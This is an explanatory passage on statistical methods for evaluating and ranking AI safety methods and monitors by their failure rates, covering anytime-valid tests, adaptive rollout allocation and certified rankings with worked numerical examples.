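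For pass-or-fail results, the score difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the factors are 1 + ξ, 1 and 1 − ξ, the same as in the bet on untied pairs. N-SCORE estimates how often each score occurs from the earlier trials and chooses the ξ that would maximise expected log growth if those estimates were correct. A larger stake gains more from a lasting difference but loses more when a win and a loss cancel out, because together they multiply wealth by 1 − ξ².

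For continuous scores, N-SCORE sorts the earlier results into a few bins before choosing the stake. The binning loses detail, but this can only slow the test down. N-SCORE updates the wealth using the exact scores, so the false-positive guarantee doesn't depend on how good the estimates are.

Graded scores can greatly shorten an evaluation. Snyder and colleagues tested pairs of policies on five simulated manipulation tasks, with a limit of 200 trials per policy. Using only success or failure, STEP needed 1,280 trials in total. With partial credit for completed subtasks, N-SCORE needed 598. On five tasks with real robots, STEP needed 376 trials and N-SCORE needed 286. The paper reports a saving of up to 70% by comparing the 598 trials with the full 2,000 simulated trials, so the figure depends partly on the size chosen for the fixed batch.

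Richter and colleagues go further and train a neural network to place the bets. Their test checks whether a language model's behaviour has changed, for example after fine-tuning (further training on new data). It scores the toxicity of outputs from the original and current models, and the network learns from earlier batches to tell the two models apart by their scores. They tried it on models whose safety training they had partly undone. Using up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even in the versions closest to the original.

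Their test can also ignore small changes. The evaluator sets a tolerance ε, and the test divides each factor by e^ε, so the bettor makes money only if the difference exceeds ε. This could suit an evaluator who would replace a cheap monitor only if it were meaningfully worse.

### An interval for the difference

An evaluator often needs to know whether B is worse than A and by how much. Snyder and colleagues explain how to apply the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas method to the difference between two scores. For failures, let Z be 1 if only B fails, −1 if only A fails and 0 otherwise, so that the average of Z is B's failure rate minus A's. For every candidate difference d, one bettor multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(Z − d) after each trial and another by 1 − λ(Z − d), with λ small enough to keep wealth from going negative. The evaluator drops d when either bettor's wealth reaches a set threshold. The remaining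 values of d form an interval, and the evaluator concludes that the methods differ once it excludes zero.

Suppose that after 1,200 rollouts per method, B alone has failed in 24 pairs and A alone in 6, a typical result for the standard pair. If each bettor spreads the initial dollar evenly over all permitted stakes and gets half of the 5% risk, the anytime-valid interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, around an observed difference of 1.5. The usual interval for a single look runs from 0.6 to 2.4. The anytime-valid interval shows that B is worse, but not by how much.

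The same untied pairs also give an interval for the ratio of the two rates. A mixture spread evenly over all values of q puts B's failure rate between 1.1 and 21 times A's. An evaluator who plans to publish a claim such as "fails four times as often" will need far more failures than one who only wants to say which method is better. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) develops intervals for comparisons of this kind.

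### What anytime validity costs

The table compares the tests on the standard pair at a one-sided false-positive risk of 5%. The averages for the SPRT and the two anytime-valid tests assume no cap. The last column gives the cap at which each test has 95% power.

| Test | Average rollouts per method | Maximum for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of untied pairs | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| Pocock, five looks | 680 | 1,400 |
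| SPRT, fourfold ratio | 630 | no maximum |
| Anytime-valid, fourfold ratio | 680 | 1,570 |
| Anytime-valid, mixture of stakes | 760 | 1,730 |

The Pocock figures rely on the normal approximation, so they are rough. The maximums for the fixed-size and anytime-valid tests are the average time it takes to collect 28, 39 and 43 untied pairs.

The mixture lets the evaluator look at any time. When B really is four times as bad, it needs on average about 20% more rollouts than the SPRT and a third fewer than the fixed-size test. Unlucky runs need more, so an evaluator who wants 95% power has to plan for about 50% more rollouts than the fixed-size test needs, although most evaluations will use far fewer.

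The test also takes many trials when the methods are equal. A bettor against equality then slowly goes broke, and the evaluator has no signal to stop before the cap. Giving up early doesn't show that the methods are similar. To show that, the evaluator needs a second bettor, who bets against the hypothesis that B fails at least four times as often as A. Each failure of A alone multiplies this bettor's wealth by 2.5, and each failure of B alone multiplies it by 0.625. If the evaluator uses both bettors, with a threshold of 20 for each, the test is an SPRT again.

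A test that stays valid at every look needs extra trials partly because it doesn't use all of its allowed false-positive risk. Because of overshoot, the fourfold bet's actual risk is about 3.7%, below the allowed 5%. A cap on the number of trials lowers the risk further, because Ville's inequality also covers looks after the cap, which the evaluator will never take. STEP has a fixed maximum number of trials and can use the whole 5%. Snyder and colleagues compared the methods on simulated pass-or-fail data for 35 pairs of success rates, with up to 1,000 trials per policy. STEP stopped after 95 trials on average and N-SCORE after 118 to 122, or about 24% to 29% more.

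In the same comparison, the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas interval for the difference took 225 trials on average to exclude zero. For the hardest pairs, with success rates 10 points apart, it excluded zero only 59% of the time, while the other statistical methods found the difference at least 95% of the time. The interval is designed to estimate the average of any bounded quantity, and it splits its stake between both directions. A bet designed for comparing two safety methods is a better choice for someone who only wants to know which fails less often.

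Staying valid at every look takes more extra data for intervals than for tests. In the earlier example with 20 failures in 1,000 rollouts, the confidence sequence was about one and a half times as wide as the single-look interval. Making it equally narrow would take around 2,300 rollouts. The ratio between the two widths grows slowly as data accumulate, because a single-look interval shrinks as √(1/n) and a standard mixture interval shrinks as √(ln n / n). More elaborate bets improve the latter rate to √(ln ln n / n), which matches the limit set by the law of the iterated logarithm. But Turner and colleagues warn that these bets have larger constants, so the standard ones may do better except in very large samples.

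If a developer grants access for two weeks and the evaluator knows roughly how many rollouts will fit, a test with a fixed maximum number of rollouts makes better use of them than an anytime-valid test. An anytime-valid test is easier to justify when nobody knows how long the evaluation will last, or when a team expects to add rollouts to the same comparison for months.

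## Where should the next rollout go when several methods compete?

The tests described so far determine when to stop comparing one pair of methods. With five methods there are ten pairs, and the evaluator also has to choose which method to run next. Running all five equally often until the closest pair is settled is simple but wasteful, because the 8% method fails so often that about a hundred rollouts are usually enough to rule it out.

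Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Each competing method is an arm, and each rollout of it is a pull. The problem doesn't arise for monitors that can share stored rollouts, because each rollout can be used to test all of them.

### Finding the best method or profiting from it

Most bandit algorithms aim to maximize total reward over all trials. Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, contrast this goal with best-arm identification, where only the quality of the final recommendation counts. They study both goals for choosing a language model, a prompt and other settings on a limited budget.

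A reward-maximizing algorithm such as UCB (upper confidence bound) always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, so it soon concentrates on the apparent winner. Xue and colleagues prove that, in their version, the number of times the algorithm picks any inferior option grows at most logarithmically with the budget. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore raises the limit on rollouts of the runner-up by the same fixed amount. This suits an advertiser, who loses money on every poor advertisement, but an evaluator needs many rollouts of the runner-up to be sure it is worse.

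In a sandboxed evaluation, a failure does no more harm than a pass, so best-arm identification is the right goal. Maximizing reward during the trials makes sense if the evaluator is comparing monitors in live use, where each missed attack does real damage.

### A limit on errors or a limit on rollouts

*Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) defines a best-arm algorithm by three parts: a rule for choosing the next arm, a rule for stopping, and the arm it names at the end. In the fixed-confidence version, the evaluator sets a maximum risk of naming the wrong arm, say 5%, and tries to use as few rollouts as possible. In the fixed-budget version, the evaluator sets the number of rollouts and tries to minimize that risk. An outside tester with one week of access has a fixed budget, while a developer testing its own safeguards may prefer fixed confidence.

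Fixed-confidence algorithms usually assume that one arm is strictly the best. If two methods both fail 0.5% of the time, neither is better, and Cho and Kallus note that existing algorithms will not finish in finite time. Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, adapts the stopping rule so that the algorithm can return any one of several equally good arms, but the evaluator must know in advance how many there are. A more practical solution is to choose a difference too small to matter, such as 0.2 percentage points, and accept any method within that distance of the best.

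### The ideal split

If the evaluator knew the five failure rates and only had to prove which method is best, how should they divide the rollouts?

Chen and colleagues answered this in 2000 for engineers who compare designs by computer simulation. Their method, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), aims for the split that Li and Cheung (2026), in *Learning with a Budget*, describe as asymptotically optimal, meaning that it approaches the best possible split as the budget grows. Let σᵢ² be the variance of one rollout of method i, which is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and let δᵢ be the gap between its failure rate and the best one. For any two methods i and j other than the best,

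Nᵢ / Nⱼ = (σᵢ²/δᵢ²) / (σⱼ²/δⱼ²).

For the best method, b,

N_b = σ_b × √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all the other methods.

The first formula follows the sample-size calculation for a single pair, in which the number of rollouts is proportional to the variance divided by the squared gap. The best method has its own formula because it is part of all four comparisons, so extra rollouts of it improve them all.

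| Failure rate | Variance | Gap to the best | Relative number | Share | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0050 | – | 284 | 35% | 5,230 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.5 points | 396 | 49% | 7,280 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 1.5 points | 87 | 11% | 1,600 |
| 4% | 0.0384 | 3.5 points | 31 | 4% | 580 |
| 8% | 0.0736 | 7.5 points | 13 | 2% | 240 |

The last column gives the rollouts needed per method to separate the best method from the runner-up with a 5% one-sided risk and 95% power, about 14,900 in total. Equal allocation would need 6,440 rollouts per method, or 32,200 in total, 2.2 times as many. The difference is about $173,000 at $10 per rollout and about $8 million at $466.

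Nearly all of the remaining rollouts go to comparing the two closest methods, the best and the runner-up. Comparing these two alone would take 12,880 rollouts, so adding three clearly worse methods to the evaluation requires only about 2,000 more.

The evaluator doesn't know the failure rates, so in practice OCBA runs in batches. The evaluator estimates the rates from the first batch, uses the formula to divide the next batch among the methods, and repeats. When failures are rare, one method may be the only one with no failures after the first batch. That method is then the current leader, but its estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives it no more rollouts. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a fraction of an imaginary failure to every method's count before estimating the rates.

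### Dropping methods one at a time

In successive elimination, the evaluator runs every surviving method equally often and drops a method once the evidence shows that another is better, so there is no need to estimate the ideal split of rollouts. Even-Dar and colleagues proposed this algorithm, and *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) lists them among the first to study the fixed-confidence problem.

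The anytime-valid bets on untied pairs can serve as the test for dropping a method. With the mixture of stakes and a threshold of 20, comparison with the 0.5% method rules out the 8% method after about 100 rollouts per method, the 4% method after 250, the 2% method after 760 and the 1% method after 5,100. The 0.5% and 1% methods each get 5,100 rollouts, so the total is about 11,300 rollouts, against 25,500 if all five methods ran to the end. A 5% guarantee on the final choice needs a somewhat higher threshold, because an error could occur in any of several comparisons.

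Successive halving is the fixed-budget counterpart. In each phase, as Li and Cheung describe it, the evaluator runs the remaining methods in turn and then drops about the worst half. Five methods take three phases, going from five to three to two to one. The evaluator drops methods on schedule, however small the difference in performance, without first testing whether they should go.

Suppose the evaluator has 3,000 rollouts and spends 1,000 on each phase, ranking the methods by all their results so far. The next table compares this halving procedure with equal allocation and with OCBA, whose formula uses the true failure rates. In the halving row, the methods are eliminated in the order of their true failure rates.

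| Rule | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | Chance of naming a wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | about 16% |
| Successive halving | 1,033 | 1,033 | 533 | 200 | 200 | about 10% |
| OCBA | 1,050 | 1,460 | 320 | 120 | 50 | about 11% |

Halving does slightly better than OCBA here, even though the OCBA row uses failure rates that no evaluator would know. OCBA assumes normally distributed results, and at this budget it gives the 8% method only about 48 rollouts. That method has a 1.8% chance of completing them without a failure and looking like the best of the five. The 2% and 4% methods can look best in the same way. This problem disappears with 14,900 rollouts, but on small budgets every method needs a minimum number of rollouts, even if the formula assigns fewer.

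### The leader and its closest rival

Elimination samples all surviving methods equally, even when the evaluator already has a good idea which two are competing for first place. Two algorithms concentrate rollouts on that pair instead.

The first is LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds), which Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues published in 2012. In each round, the leader is the method with the lowest observed failure rate. The challenger is the other method with the lowest lower confidence limit, since its true failure rate could plausibly be the lowest of the rest. The evaluator runs one more rollout of each, and stops when the leader's upper limit is below the lower limits of all the others.

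If the five methods have failed 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times after 200 rollouts each, ordinary 95% limits put the failure rate of the leader, the method with one failure, below about 2.4%. The lower limits for the others are 0.2%, 0.7%, 2% and 5%. (A real test would use wider, anytime-valid limits.) The last method is already ruled out because its lower limit is above the leader's upper limit. The next two rollouts go to the leader and the method with two failures.

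Top-two sampling, which Daniel Russo introduced in 2016, chooses the pair at random instead. The evaluator first uses the results to work out how plausible each possible failure rate is for each method, then draws one plausible rate per method. The method with the lowest draw is the leader. The evaluator redraws until a different method has the lowest draw, and that method is the challenger. The next rollout goes to the leader with a preset probability β, often one half, and otherwise to the challenger. A method that has failed 16 times in 200 almost never has the lowest draw, so it gets almost no further rollouts, but it is never formally dropped and can get more if the others start to fail.

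Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that these algorithms do as well as possible for the chosen β, which may not be the best β. How much that matters depends on how large a share of the rollouts the best method should get.

### The fewest rollouts that any algorithm needs

In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) derived that share and a lower limit on the number of rollouts. They reasoned that to name the 0.5% method as best with confidence, an evaluator needs results that would be unlikely under any set of rates in which another method is best. For each rival, the hardest alternative to rule out is one in which the rival and the 0.5% method have the same rate m, between their true rates.

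Let d(p, m) be the average evidence that one rollout provides against the rate m when the true rate is p. As in the SPRT, evidence here is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

d(p, m) = p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − m)].

If a share w₁ of the rollouts goes to the best method and a share wᵢ to rival i, the average evidence per rollout against that rival is

w₁ × d(p₁, m) + wᵢ × d(pᵢ, m),

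at the value of m that makes the sum smallest. The weakest of the four comparisons holds up the decision, so the best shares are the ones that make the weakest comparison as strong as possible. Call the evidence per rollout at those shares 1/T\*. In the form that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use, the average number of rollouts is then

E[N] ≥ T\* × ln[1/(2.4δ)],

where δ is the permitted risk of naming the wrong method. A slightly tighter version replaces the logarithm with (1 − 2δ) × ln[(1 − δ)/δ]. At a risk of 5% this is 2.65, the same number that appears in Wald's formula for the average length of an SPRT.

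For the five methods, with failure rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, T\* is about 2,450, which gives a lower limit of about 6,500 rollouts. Any algorithm that keeps its error risk at or below 5% for every possible set of failure rates needs at least that many on average in this case. If the evaluator runs all five methods equally often, the limit rises to about 15,500. Successive elimination falls between these limits, at around 11,300.

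The optimal split gives 50% of rollouts to the best method, 45% to the runner-up, and 4%, 1% and 0.3% to the others. OCBA's split is different because OCBA minimises the random error in the observed rates after a fixed number of rollouts, whereas this calculation maximises the average speed at which evidence builds up. Top-two sampling with β at one half loses very little in this example because the best method should get almost exactly half of the rollouts.

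Garivier and Kaufmann also gave an algorithm that reaches the limit, called Track-and-Stop. It repeats four steps:

1. Give a few rollouts to any method that has fallen behind a minimum, which grows roughly as the square root of the total so far.
2. Estimate the failure rates and calculate the best shares as if the estimates were correct.
3. Run the methods so that their actual shares move towards the calculated ones.
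4. Stop when the evidence against the closest rival exceeds a threshold.

The calculated shares change when the estimates change. According to *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021), the evaluator can follow either the latest shares or the running total of all the shares calculated so far. The running total shifts more slowly after a single surprising batch.

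*Open Problem* (2023) explains that T\* exactly measures the difficulty of the fixed-confidence problem in the limit as the permitted risk approaches zero, because the average number of trials Track-and-Stop needs then matches the lower bound. For a fixed budget, Garivier and Kaufmann could only conjecture a similar limit on how fast the risk of error can fall.

At a 5% risk, the theory is a poor guide to the number of rollouts. In the version by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the threshold after t rollouts of K methods is

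ln[(K − 1)/δ] + 5 × ln(t + 1) + 2.

With five methods and 10,000 rollouts, the threshold is about 52, compared with the 2.65 in the lower limit. The evidence would reach the threshold only after about 160,000 rollouts, 25 times the lower limit. The threshold is so high because it has to hold for rewards of many different sizes. The algorithm is still optimal in theory, because the first term outgrows the others as δ shrinks towards zero. For pass-or-fail results, an evaluator can divide rollouts in the same shares but use anytime-valid tests, which are much less demanding.

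Cho and Kallus address the same problem by relaxing the guarantee. Their algorithm cannot stop before a minimum sample size, and it controls the error risk only approximately, with the approximation improving as that minimum grows. In simulations it needed up to 33% fewer samples on average than existing methods. For safety methods, the approximation depends on the number of failures. A minimum of 500 rollouts may be too low for the 0.5% method, which would produce only two or three failures by then.

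### What rare failures change

All of these algorithms use early results to decide which methods deserve more rollouts. When failures are rare, the early results are mostly noise. Suppose the evaluator runs the standard pair equally often and then looks at which method has failed more:

| Rollouts of each | The 0.5% method has failed more often | Both have failed equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 36% |
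| 200 | 5% | 8% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

An evaluator who drops whichever of the two methods is behind after 50 rollouts, tossing a coin if they are tied, discards the better one 27% of the time.

LUCB also has trouble choosing a challenger, because all methods without a failure tie with a lower confidence limit of zero. The square-root minimum in Track-and-Stop is small compared with the number of rollouts it usually takes to see a failure. After 10,000 total rollouts, it guarantees each method only about 100, and the method with a 0.5% failure rate gets through 100 rollouts without a failure 61% of the time.

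Early bad luck also tends to last. If the best method fails once in its first 50 rollouts, which happens about a fifth of the time, its observed failure rate is 2%, and an adaptive rule will send most of the next rollouts to other methods. The method then gets few rollouts that could correct its estimate, whereas a method that starts well gets enough to bring its estimate back up to its true failure rate. The observed failure rates after adaptive allocation are therefore biased, and the evaluator should not publish them as ordinary estimates.

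After 50 rollouts, the 8% method will have failed about four times, and it has only a 1.5% chance of having no failures. The evaluator can therefore drop methods early if they have failed many times, but shouldn't rank the ones that have failed once or not at all. An elimination rule with a proper test does this automatically, because a difference of one or two failures never reaches the threshold. Successive halving drops methods on a schedule instead, so its first phase should be long enough for the methods worth dropping to have failed several times. Dropping methods with failure rates of 4% or more takes about 100 to 200 rollouts each.

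### A faster calculation for rare events

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied best-arm identification for rare events. Their example is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an advertisement and few of those who click buy anything. They look for the arm with the highest average reward, and assume that rarer rewards are larger, so that the averages stay comparable. A safety evaluator would face a similar problem when comparing a method that often fails in small ways with one that rarely fails but causes great damage when it does. The problem is simpler if every failure counts the same.

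Track-and-Stop recalculates the best shares again and again, and this takes a lot of computing when rewards can have many sizes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the fact that the number of rare events in many trials closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. For pass-or-fail results their approximation reduces to

d(p, m) ≈ p × ln(p/m) + m − p.

In the example with five methods this changes T\* by less than 1%.

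They also show that as events become rarer, each arm other than the best and the runner-up should get only enough samples to produce a handful of events. The same pattern appears in the five-method example, where the best split of 6,500 rollouts gives the methods with failure rates of 2%, 4% and 8% about 230, 57 and 18 rollouts, which produce on average 5, 2 and 1.5 failures.

The experiments compared the approximate algorithm with the exact one in four settings, with 100 runs of each and a permitted risk of 1%:

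| Setting | Samples, exact | Samples, approximate | Seconds, exact | Seconds, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 arms, equally rare | 0.93 million | 0.98 million | 620 | 52 |
| 3 arms, unequally rare | 1.21 million | 1.23 million | 97 | 7 |
| 5 arms, equally rare | 2.03 million | 2.22 million | 1,861 | 290 |
| 5 arms, unequally rare | 14.93 million | 16.87 million | 152 | 24 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise this as a speed-up of 6 to 12 times with 1% to 13% more samples, though the speed-up in the second row is nearly 15 times.

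This tradeoff makes sense for an advertiser, because showing an advertisement once more costs almost nothing, but it would be far too expensive for a safety evaluator. In the third row, the approximation saves 26 minutes of computing but uses 190,000 more samples, which would cost $1.9 million at $10 per rollout. An evaluator with pass-or-fail results doesn't need the approximation anyway, since the exact formula for d is just as easy to calculate. For safety evaluation, the useful part of the paper is its findings about the shares. The sample counts are discouraging, since separating three arms took about a million samples when rewards occurred at rates of around one in a thousand.

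### Evidence from ranking translation systems

The largest recent test of adaptive allocation on AI models comes from machine translation, where human judging is the main expense. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) used data from 37 evaluation campaigns held between 2023 and 2025, in which judges scored 290,000 translations in total. Each campaign covered one language pair in one year, with an average of 15 models and 570 texts. Because the complete scores already existed, Zouhar and colleagues could replay each campaign using fewer scores, try different rules for choosing which model to score next, and compare the resulting rankings with the full one.

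Every rule began by scoring five texts for all models. The measure of success was a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top places, where 1 means perfect agreement with the full ranking. These are averages over all budgets, with the texts in random order:

| Rule | Weighted rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 0.924 |
| UCB | 0.943 |
| Successive rejects (drops one model at a time) | 0.949 |
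| Sampling in proportion to 1/rank | 0.951 |
| Greedy choice with access to the full ranking | 0.951 |

The simple rule of sampling by rank did as well as a greedy rule that was given the answers. The increase from 0.924 to 0.951 means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs, weighted by importance, fell from 3.8% to about 2.5%. UCB, which is designed to maximise reward, gained less than the rules designed for ranking. Organisers of the 2026 round of the same competition have already adopted adaptive sampling for their live human evaluation.

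Sampling by rank comes from a square-root rule. Suppose a mistake about model i matters in proportion to a weight ωᵢ, and every model's scores have the same variance σ². If model i gets nᵢ evaluations and the total number of evaluations is fixed, the evaluator wants to minimise Σ ωᵢσ²/nᵢ. This sum is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to √ωᵢ. Zouhar and colleagues give first place a weight of 1, second place 1/4, third place 1/9 and so on, so the number of evaluations for each place should be proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

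This rule doesn't account for how close the methods are. Among the five safety methods, it gives 44% of the rollouts to the best and only 22% to the runner-up, less than half of what OCBA gives the runner-up. To separate the closest pair, equal allocation needs 1.3 times as many rollouts as this rule and 2.2 times as many as OCBA.

The five-text warm-up doesn't transfer to rare safety failures either. Every translation gets a score between 0 and 1, so even five texts give some information about a model. But if the evaluator runs each of the five safety methods five times, there is a 45% chance that no run fails, which would make the first ranking arbitrary. The study is good evidence that adaptive allocation works when each trial is informative, but it didn't test rare failures.

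Safety evaluators should still copy one detail of the design, by shuffling their scenarios first and then running every method through the same list. All models in the study worked through the texts in the same order, so the texts seen by a model with fewer evaluations had also been seen by every model with more. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this overlap makes the estimated difference between two models as precise as possible, provided that some texts are harder than others. The order has to be random. When they put the easy texts first and compared plain averages, the correlation for successive rejects fell from 0.949 to 0.749, because the surviving models moved on to harder texts and looked worse than the ones already dropped. Predicting the missing scores from each text's difficulty raised the correlation to 0.912.

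### When rollouts differ in price

Adaptive rules usually measure the budget in rollouts, but rollouts of different methods can differ in price and running time. A safeguard that calls a second large model may cost several times as much per rollout as a simple filter. To compare two methods as precisely as possible for a given sum of money, the evaluator should make the number of rollouts of each method proportional to σᵢ/√cᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of method i's outcomes and cᵢ is its price per rollout. If the outcomes of both methods are equally variable and one costs four times as much per rollout, it should get half as many rollouts as the other.

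Li and Cheung extend successive halving to this case. Their algorithm sets aside part of every limited resource, such as money, computing time or staff hours, for each phase, so methods that use a lot can't exhaust the budget before the last remaining methods are compared. They prove that the algorithm's risk of error is close to the lowest possible, and that unpredictable resource use can make the problem strictly harder than fixed use with the same average. This applies to agent rollouts, whose length depends on what the agent does.

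The evaluator may also care about more than one kind of failure. A monitor that misses fewer attacks may raise more false alarms, so there may be no single best method. Xue and colleagues' fixed-budget algorithm is designed to find all the options that no other option beats on every measure. It takes each option's cost into account when dividing the budget, and drops an option from testing once it is clear whether that option belongs in the set. For monitors, a simpler approach is to set them all to the same false-alarm rate beforehand and look for the one with the lowest miss rate.

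## How can a whole ranking be certified?

To find the best method, the evaluator only has to show that it beats each of the others. To produce a complete ranking, the evaluator also has to put those others in order. M methods form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so five methods need 10 comparisons, ten need 45 and twenty need 190.

Each additional comparison increases the chance of a false claim. Suppose all five methods fail equally often, and the evaluator tests each of the ten pairs once, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction. The chance of at least one false claim is then about 29%. It would be 40% if the tests were independent, but errors tend to occur together in pairs that share a method. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false claim across all comparisons the family-wise error rate. A ranking is certified at 5% if the procedure that produced it keeps this rate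 at or below 5%.

### Splitting the risk

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk equally among all possible claims. Five methods form 10 pairs, and each pair allows two claims, "A fails less often than B" and the reverse, so each of the 20 claims gets 5%/20 = 0.25%. In an anytime-valid test, the wealth needed to make a claim rises from 1/0.05 = 20 to 1/0.0025 = 400. In the standard pair with a 60% stake, B now has to fail 13 times without a failure of A, instead of 7, and the average test grows from 680 to about 1,300 rollouts per method.

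Adding methods increases the evidence needed by less than the number of pairs suggests. When a difference is real, wealth grows exponentially, so the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Twenty methods allow 380 claims and raise the threshold to 7,600, but reaching it takes only about 1.5 times as much evidence as reaching 400.

Sture Holm published a less strict correction in 1979. The evaluator tests the claim with the strongest evidence at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first claim that misses its limit. The total risk of passing any false claim is still at most 5%. Suppose m of the 20 claims are false. When the evaluator tests the first of these, all m remain, so the divisor is at least m and the limit is 5%/m or less. If that claim misses its limit, testing stops and no false claim passes. A false claim can therefore pass only if at least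 one of the m meets a limit of 5%/m, and the chance of that is at most m × 5%/m = 5%.

With five methods, Holm's correction saves little. Once nine pairs are settled, eleven claims remain: two for the last pair and the nine reverse claims, which never pass. So the threshold for the last pair is 11 × 20 = 220 instead of 400. With the mixture of stakes, typical results would separate the 0.5% and 1% methods after about 8,100 rollouts each instead of 8,900, and the whole ranking would take about 23,300 instead of 25,300.

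### Passing the budget along a graph

Bretz and colleagues generalised Holm's idea in 2009. In their graphical procedure, every claim i has a share αᵢ of the total risk, its budget. Arrows between the claims carry weights, and wᵢⱼ is the fraction of claim i's budget that goes to claim j once claim i passes:

αⱼ ← αⱼ + αᵢ × wᵢⱼ.

The evaluator then removes claim i and redirects the arrows that led to it:

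wⱼₖ ← (wⱼₖ + wⱼᵢ × wᵢₖ) / (1 − wⱼᵢ × wᵢⱼ).

Equal budgets and equal weights reproduce Holm's correction. In a chain, known as fixed-sequence testing, the whole 5% goes to one claim and moves to the next when that claim passes. This needs the least evidence per claim if every claim in the chain is true and detectable. But if the evaluator puts the 0.5% and 1% methods first, the other claims get none of the 5% until thousands of rollouts have been run.

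### Rankings with gaps

An evaluator who runs out of rollouts before settling every pair still has a partial ranking. For example, after 1,200 rollouts of each of the five methods, typical results would settle six of the ten pairs under Holm's correction. The 8% method is worse than all the others, and the 4% method is worse than the 0.5% and 1% methods.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) turns such results into a range of ranks for each competitor. A competitor's best possible rank is one plus the number of competitors certified as better than it, and its worst is M minus the number certified as worse.

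| True failure rate | Certified better than | Certified worse than | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4%, 8% | – | 1–3 |
| 1% | 4%, 8% | – | 1–3 |
| 2% | 8% | – | 1–4 |
| 4% | 8% | 0.5%, 1% | 3–4 |
| 8% | – | all others | 5 |

The 1% and 4% methods are distinguishable from each other, but the 2% method is not yet distinguishable from either. "Not yet distinguishable" means that the evidence so far is too weak to order the pair at the chosen risk. It therefore doesn't mean "equal", and it doesn't sort the methods into separate groups. A developer who only wants to discard the worst method can already do so, after 6,000 rollouts instead of 23,300.

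Certified claims can also imply others without new data. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This inference by transitivity adds no risk of error, because its conclusion can be false only if one of the first two claims is false.

### How AnyRank works

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines a graphical procedure with N-SCORE, the anytime-valid test for robot policies. Graphical procedures were designed for data that are already complete. If an evaluator stops comparing a pair as soon as its budget is large enough, and that budget depends on the results of other pairs, an anytime-valid p-value remains valid but an ordinary one does not.

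The evaluator fixes the graph before the first trial and makes two copies. The evaluator updates one as pairs are settled and uses it to choose trials. The other stays unchanged until the end, when the evaluator produces the final ranking by applying the graphical procedure to it once with the p-values. Changing the starting budgets after seeing results would break the guarantee.

A prior can set these budgets. It might come from a simulator, a few earlier trials or an expert's guess. If dᵢ is the predicted gap between the two policies in pair i, the pair starts with

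αᵢ = α × exp(γdᵢ) / Σ exp(γdⱼ).

Pairs that look easy start with more of the error budget, so that they finish early and their share can move to the harder pairs. The constant γ sets how far the evaluator trusts the prior. At γ = 0 all pairs start with equal shares, as in Holm's correction, and as γ grows the graph approaches a chain from the easiest pair to the hardest. A poor prior increases the number of trials needed but not the risk of a false ranking.

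To choose a policy for the next trial, AnyRank scores each policy by the largest budget among its unsettled pairs, counting only pairs in which it has had no more trials than the other policy. It then draws a policy at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. As written, this formula barely affects which policy is drawn. At a total risk of 10%, no score exceeds 0.1, so the policy with the highest score is at most 1.105 times as likely to be drawn as one whose pairs are all settled. Someone applying the rule to safety methods should multiply the scores by a large constant and skip the settled methods.

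### What AnyRank saved

The largest saving came from four policies in RoboArena, a crowd-sourced evaluation of robots on real hardware. With earlier trials as the prior, AnyRank needed around 50% fewer trials than a sequential Bonferroni procedure to settle all six pairs. On synthetic data, with up to 5,000 trials per policy, the results were:

| Policies | Trials, AnyRank | Trials, Bonferroni | Pairs settled by both |
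|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,554 | 1,683 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 3,259 | 5,191 | 45 of 45 |
| 15 | about 38,000 | over 42,000 | 102 of 105 |
| 20 | about 57,000 | over 63,000 | 185 of 190 |

The saving is 37% for ten policies but 8% to 10% in the other rows. The totals jump between ten and fifteen policies because a few pairs are too close to settle and use up trials until they reach the cap. For fifteen policies with a cap of 500 trials per policy, AnyRank settled 98 pairs in 6,705 trials, while Bonferroni settled 93 in 6,742.

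The prior made little difference to the number of trials AnyRank needed. In a towel-folding task where a video simulator predicted the real results well (a correlation of 0.89), AnyRank needed 195 trials with the prior and 204 without it. In a task where the prior was misleading, it needed slightly more trials with the prior than without. A chain ordered by the prior needed the fewest trials on the towel task, 188, but got stuck when Badithela and colleagues used it to rank seven RoboArena policies.

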